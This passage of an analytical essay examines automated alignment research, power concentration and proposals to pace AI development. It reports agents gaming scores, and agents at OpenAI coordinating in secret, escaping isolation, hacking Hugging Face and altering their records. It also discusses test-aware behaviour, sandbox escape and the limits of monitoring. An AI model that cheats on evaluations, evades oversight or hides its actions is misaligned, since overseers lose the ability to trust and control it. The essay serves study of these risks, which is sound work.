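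The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, after spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, typically within a working day. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

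Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. The fixes may have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten improved models scored lower on a test of this, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these drops was statistically clear, because the test could reliably detect only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points.

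In a harder trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Of these experiments, this is the closest to what a workforce would do between the two stages, because it involved aligning a more capable system. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. A superintelligence would be much further ahead of its human-level supervisors.

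The experiments give conflicting evidence on how well this work can be divided among agents. In April, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, and giving each one a different starting point produced better results. In August, starting from human ideas made no measurable difference, even when each agent got a different one. The agents shared their findings in both experiments. When Chen and colleagues prevented this in a single run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. Neither experiment provides much evidence of what 400,000 agents could do on one problem.

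### Problems without a score

Agents have no score to improve for some of the most worrying alignment failures, because these failures are new or never appeared in weaker models. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could get an excellent score and still be dangerous. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

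Scores can also reward cheating. In the April experiment, some agents found the correct answer to a test question by submitting both possible answers and seeing which one raised their score. On programming problems, they ran the code instead of learning from the weak model. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. In August, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result. Those agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a workforce that tries hard to hide its cheating.

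Christiano thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If this is right, an AI doing safety research might try to make its work convincing rather than correct. AI reviewers wouldn't easily solve the problem, since the models tested in *TASTE* were barely better than chance at judging safety proposals.

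The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* replies that automated researchers could first run experiments to test and improve the methods people use to check AI output. It is often possible to score a checking method even when the research itself can't be scored. For instance, one team of agents could hide a flaw in a model or a research paper, and another could try to find it. The company would know what the flaw was, so it could see which methods worked. A method that finds planted flaws might still miss natural ones, but it would be better than an untested one.

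Chen and colleagues also made their agents easier to check. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a separate model compared the description with the code. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers train agents only to get good results, and suggest also training them to produce work that people can follow.

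### A misaligned workforce

The AIs doing the research might have aims that nobody intended. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Even if they only did slightly worse work on safety than on everything else, they could use up all the time between the two stages and leave people with false confidence.

People disagree about how well a company can rule this out today. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, the report calls it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models are better at hiding their abilities, or more often aware that they are being tested, than Anthropic believes.

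Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

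Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In November, another METR team with much more access also judged the risk from the July models to be low. But the team thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

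The reason for reassurance in October wouldn't apply between the two stages. AI that can do all of a company's research would be more capable than the July models, and there would be far more of it. If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, the company would need much better evidence about alignment before it trusted such a workforce with safety research.

A human-level workforce still has advantages over a superhuman one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current models to be fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. If a company held AI ability steady, people would have a better chance of noticing the systems' mistakes. The company could also give the same task to models with different training and compare their answers, so that one model's hidden aims would be less likely to affect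 all the work. Cheaper AI also makes monitoring cheaper. After a hundredfold fall in running costs, a company could have ten copies check each piece of work and still spend about a ninth of what the work alone used to cost. But if the checkers are copies of the worker, they may share its aims and blind spots.

### Danger in numbers

A workforce of this size might be dangerous without being superhuman. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that hundreds of millions of AI systems working together could defeat humanity even if they were no more capable than people. The efficiency stage would produce such numbers by design. Copies that were cheaper to run could also survive more easily outside the company, since they would need less stolen computing power.

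Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, though they were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. They gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Christiano thinks this followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take control altogether.

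A company could reduce the danger by assigning fewer agents to safety research. With the lower payoff in the worked example, 4,000 researchers would still make a quarter as much progress as 400,000. The company could also keep teams apart and give each one only the access it needs. Separation would slow progress somewhat, because agents learn from one another's results, and it can fail, as the OpenAI incident showed. Running fewer agents would also leave chips idle, and the company would be tempted to use them for something else, including training the next model.

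### An interval of weeks

The time between the stages may be too short for any of this. If the company is already training a more capable model when costs start to fall, the interval lasts only until that training ends. Three weeks of research at six times the normal speed would equal about four months of ordinary work, and people would have little time to read the results.

Some forecasts leave even less time to act. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". According to the article, most people in AI safety still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

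One reply is that much of the work can start before full automation. The agents in Anthropic's experiments were far from replacing a whole research staff, but they could already improve a model's scores on a set of tests. People can write more of those tests now, find out which ones agents can cheat on, and collect examples of good safety research for training. If a company waited until the interval began, its AI researchers might spend the first weeks deciding what to measure.

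The other reply is that a company can lengthen the interval by delaying its next training run. It would risk losing customers or its lead to a competitor, unless laws or an agreed pause applied to both. It would also need a rule for when to resume. A fixed number of months is easy to check, but the delay could end before the important questions are answered. Requiring better evidence of alignment would address those questions directly, if someone other than the AI workforce could judge the evidence.

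## Who would gain power, and where the process could be seen or paused

The faster AI improves, the bigger the lead a company loses by waiting for its rivals to catch up. Suppose one company is three months ahead of the next, and both start improving their AI ten times as fast. If the rival stays three months behind, the gap grows to 30 months of progress at today's pace.

The table shows how this affects efficiency, using Tadepalli's pooled estimate of a 2.5-fold yearly gain in runtime efficiency and a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency.

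| Leader's advantage over a rival three months behind | At today's pace | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, measured at today's pace | 3 months | 30 months |
| Runtime efficiency | 1.26 times | 9.9 times |
| Training efficiency | 1.3 times | 16 times |

With equal numbers of chips, the leader can run 26% more AI researchers than its rival at today's pace, and almost ten times as many at the faster pace. A rival with twice the leader's chips would have about 1.6 times as many AI researchers as the leader at today's pace (2 ÷ 1.26), but only about a fifth as many at the faster pace.

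Amodei thinks the top US companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If progress were ten times faster, a lead of six to 12 months would equal five to ten years of progress at today's pace. Ord expects wider gaps to make a winner-take-all contest more likely. If progress levels off, though, a rival three months behind catches up three months later, so the leader keeps its advantage only if it does something in the meantime that others can't undo.

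In the efficiency stage, the leader's main advantage is having more AI workers. Other companies can respond by using more chips, and a government with enough experts of its own can still follow the work. In the superintelligence stage, the leader has more capable AI, and more chips or experts might not make up for that. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states and companies work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

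### Why needing more chips would spread power

A software-only explosion favours whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms. Forethought expects one to happen first in the US, where most of the world's AI chips and leading developers are. If it went far enough, a single company could get far ahead of everyone else.

An explosion that also needed better chips would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would give those countries some influence. One that needed far more chips would also depend on mining, construction and energy, so it would involve countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Involving more countries wouldn't necessarily make the process more democratic. Forethought thinks authoritarian governments may be better placed to expand industry at that speed.

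Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. They include takeovers by the AI itself, by developers using it, and by a hostile state working with it. Building that many chip factories would slow the developer down and make it obvious to the world how powerful AI had become. It would also give suppliers influence over the developer. If OpenAI depended on ASML for its next advance, for example, ASML and the Dutch government could ask for safety measures in return.

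Greenblatt and Mallen estimate about a 75% chance that a developer could skip this expansion, assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. They estimate about a 60% chance that it actually happens that way. They say they might revise both numbers, and they concede that their definition is awkward. It depends on whether an AI would have a good chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI, and a commenter points out that today's systems might already meet that condition.

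Of the possible orders, power would spread most widely if efficiency gains came first and a wait for chips followed, because the leader would need help from several countries.

### Leaks and copies

An efficiency method is often easier to copy than a chip factory. An employee can take the idea for a better kernel to a new employer, and a thief who copies a model gets the efficiency gains built into it. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing US companies' models.

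If a thief with a twentieth of the leader's chips steals the model after a hundredfold gain in runtime efficiency, the thief can run five times as many AI researchers as the leader had at the start. The efficiency stage therefore makes theft more rewarding and lowers the number of chips a group needs to become dangerous.

If every developer has the same software method, each one's AI workforce grows by the same factor, so the developer with the most chips gains the most AI researchers. A leak of its method could therefore quickly put the leader in software behind a rival with more chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress were ten times faster, however, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, so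 copying would have to get faster too.

### Seizing power and striking first

Anyone who wants to seize power in a country has so far needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse to help. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the number of people who need to cooperate. They cite a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to take power. They also worry that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence important decision-makers individually.

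In an efficiency stage, a few executives or officials who control the chips could gain the equivalent of millions of staff without recruiting or persuading anyone. But these AI workers would be no cleverer than the people in the courts, the army and rival companies, and most of them would be useful only for work on a computer. A group that tried to seize power at this stage would probably still need human allies, whereas a group with a superintelligence might not.

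If a government expects a rival's lead in AI to become a decisive military lead, for example in cyberwarfare, it has a reason to threaten or attack the rival before that happens. This reason could be strongest between the two stages, when superintelligence looks close but the leader can't yet use it to defend its data centres.

Poor information would add to the danger, because a government that couldn't tell an efficiency stage from ordinary business might miss one, or might assume one was under way at a data centre that was only serving customers. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents, agree on what counts as an early warning, and run war games. They also want governments to say whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research.

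### What outsiders could see

An efficiency stage might be invisible from outside the company. The company would have the same chips in the same buildings, drawing roughly the same power. It would need no large training run, and it could keep its cheaper models to itself without cutting prices.

Existing laws mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as their legislatures passed them in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶.

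The first fully automated researchers would probably be well above both thresholds, since Davidson and Houlden assume a training run of 10²⁸ operations. But the number of operations used to train a model doesn't change when the company runs more copies of it, or when running costs fall a hundredfold. And after a thousandfold gain in training efficiency, the company could train an equally capable researcher with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

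A much larger run in the second stage would exceed the thresholds, but so would the runs before it. On fixed chips, a run with a million times the effective compute might use only about six times as many operations, because better software would supply the rest. Regulators who counted only operations could mistake the run that produced a superintelligence for a fairly ordinary upgrade.

Some rules cover how companies use AI internally. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what companies should measure.

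One proposal is for companies to report a set of indicators to governments and outside auditors. Ord adds generation time, and suggests requiring leading companies to report it for both pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. The table applies these indicators to the two-stage scenario.

| Indicator | Proposed by | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research contributions that AI produces | Chan and colleagues | How close the company is to full automation |
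| Pace of improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Chan and colleagues | An efficiency stage, if the company reports running costs separately from training costs |
| Split of research spending between people, experiments and running AI | Chan and colleagues | How much the company relies on AI labour, and whether experiments are holding it back |
| Effects of data, slow experiments and tasks that need people | Chan and colleagues | Whether the feedback loop is likely to stall |
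| Generation time | Ord | Whether new models are replacing old ones faster |
| Rules for internal use, human oversight and reports of incidents | Chan and colleagues | Whether people still control the workforce |

Generation time would be more useful for spotting the second stage than the first. A company could improve its kernels and scaffolding every day while each pretraining run still took three months, so it would report the same generation times even if its AI workforce had grown tenfold. The chip time needed for a fixed set of research tasks would be a better sign of the first stage, provided that someone outside the company chose the tasks.

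Someone also has to check the figures. Chan and colleagues suggest having independent evaluators test a new system before a company uses it internally, or placing auditors inside the company, as the US does with inspectors at nuclear plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. OpenAI later made a similar commitment. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

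### Pausing before full automation

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but didn't call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about what should come next. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but still preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

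Amodei, who also signed, argued in September that slowing down by a year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal about dangerous AI from today's models. He said slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for that.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on November 30 and outlines US legislation. It proposes risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, safety requirements that companies must meet before going further, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models' capabilities.

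If each model takes three months to train and the company needs it to develop the next one, the wait would lengthen each round from three months to five or six. The company could then complete about two rounds a year instead of four. The wait would also set a minimum generation time for this loop, which, by Ord's analysis, rules out growth to infinity by a fixed date.

The company could keep doing research with its existing models, so the overall delay would be shorter than this suggests. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, models the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). His median estimates are that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are highly uncertain,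 and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which makes the estimated delay longer.

The proposal doesn't cover the efficiency stage. A cheaper version of an existing model isn't significantly more capable, so under the proposal a company could cut running costs a hundredfold and put the extra copies to work the same day. Amodei lists making the arithmetic on Anthropic's chips more efficient among the company's "mundane and unremarkable" uses of AI. In the two-stage scenario, that kind of work makes the AI workforce grow.

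A rule that covered the efficiency stage would have to limit the amount of AI labour as well as its ability. Lifland favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research, but a fixed cap would weaken as each chip did more work. If a law cut the compute for running AI researchers to a tenth, a tenfold gain in runtime efficiency would restore the workforce. That would take two and a half years if efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, or less than four months at eight times that pace. The cap would stay effective for longer if it also covered compute for experiments, because extra researchers can't easily replace experiments.

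Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. One model for such a deal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in 2026. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. If China refused any deal and was determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, and try to slow China down.

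Before full automation, people still understand and do part of the research, and no company yet has millions of AI workers that it could lose control of. Choosing when to pause is difficult because automation rises gradually, and a company could argue at almost any point that its AI still needed human help.

### Pausing between the stages

A pause between the stages would leave a company with millions of capable AI researchers for safety work. None of the 2026 proposals is designed for this point, and a pause here would be hard to enforce. Outsiders might not know that the efficiency stage had begun, and many discoveries that make AI cheaper can also make it more capable.

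If costs kept falling during the pause, a stolen copy of the model would become more dangerous every month. A company with a three-month lead could pause for only about three months before its nearest rival caught up. A longer pause would need an agreement between the two companies, and evaluators at both to check what their AI researchers were doing.

### Pausing before a much larger run

The start of a large training run is easier to identify. The run takes up a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months, so an inspector with access to the data centre could see it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that nobody can yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

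OpenAI has already paused training twice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, early evidence that its next model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet.

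Both pauses followed a specific failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters more in this scenario because the AI workforce would work inside the company. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI also withheld GPT‑6.1 Astra from the public, partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of its task, but withholding a model from customers doesn't by itself stop a company from using it for research.

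Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also stopped using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days, except for safety work. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Keeping to the 14-day rule throughout would delay full automation by about two weeks, a larger effect because the rule applies to every new model.

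Research continues while a training run is delayed, and the run can use the results when it starts. If training efficiency doubled every month, a run that started three months late would have eight times the effective compute. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the models in between. A pause before a large run would therefore need a limit on the size of the jump that follows. The pause also wouldn't help much if the AI workforce found a new design that didn't need an unusually large run.

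### Objections to pacing

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees Amodei's plan as a way for the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control it. The charge of regulatory capture applies more to expensive audits than to the waiting period, because if only models that advance the frontier have to wait, the leader bears most of the delay and its followers get time to catch up.

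The worry about officials is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one, causing the concentration of power that pacing is supposed to prevent. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep decisions from being arbitrary or secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of AI risk is so immature, but would still rather give the government the power to slow companies down than trust companies to judge their own work.

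Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a pause is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. There is some evidence for the delay, since Anthropic disclosed a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Mandatory reports might not settle such doubts. thezvi supports requiring them but thinks a company determined to game them could do so fairly easily.

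Waiting also harms people who need what AI might discover. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI were advancing medicine ten times as fast as today, a 90-day pause would delay by 90 days as much progress as medicine now makes in two and a half years, and some patients would die waiting. The harm from one such pause is small compared with the benefit of a real reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but the many years of waiting that Lifland has in mind would need a much stronger case.

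Other critics fear that China would pull ahead. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay full automation by about two months, or a sixth to a third of a US lead of six to 12 months. The US could probably accept a delay of that length once and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead in a slowdown of several years unless China slowed down too.

The Frontier Act, one of several bills before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Members of both parties introduced it in July. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar renewed the call for a ban in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As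 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and could veto any of these bills. Even after their large gains in November, Democrats would need at least 11 senators and about 40 representatives from outside their party to override a veto. 80,000 Hours thinks narrower measures could pass sooner, including one requiring companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones.
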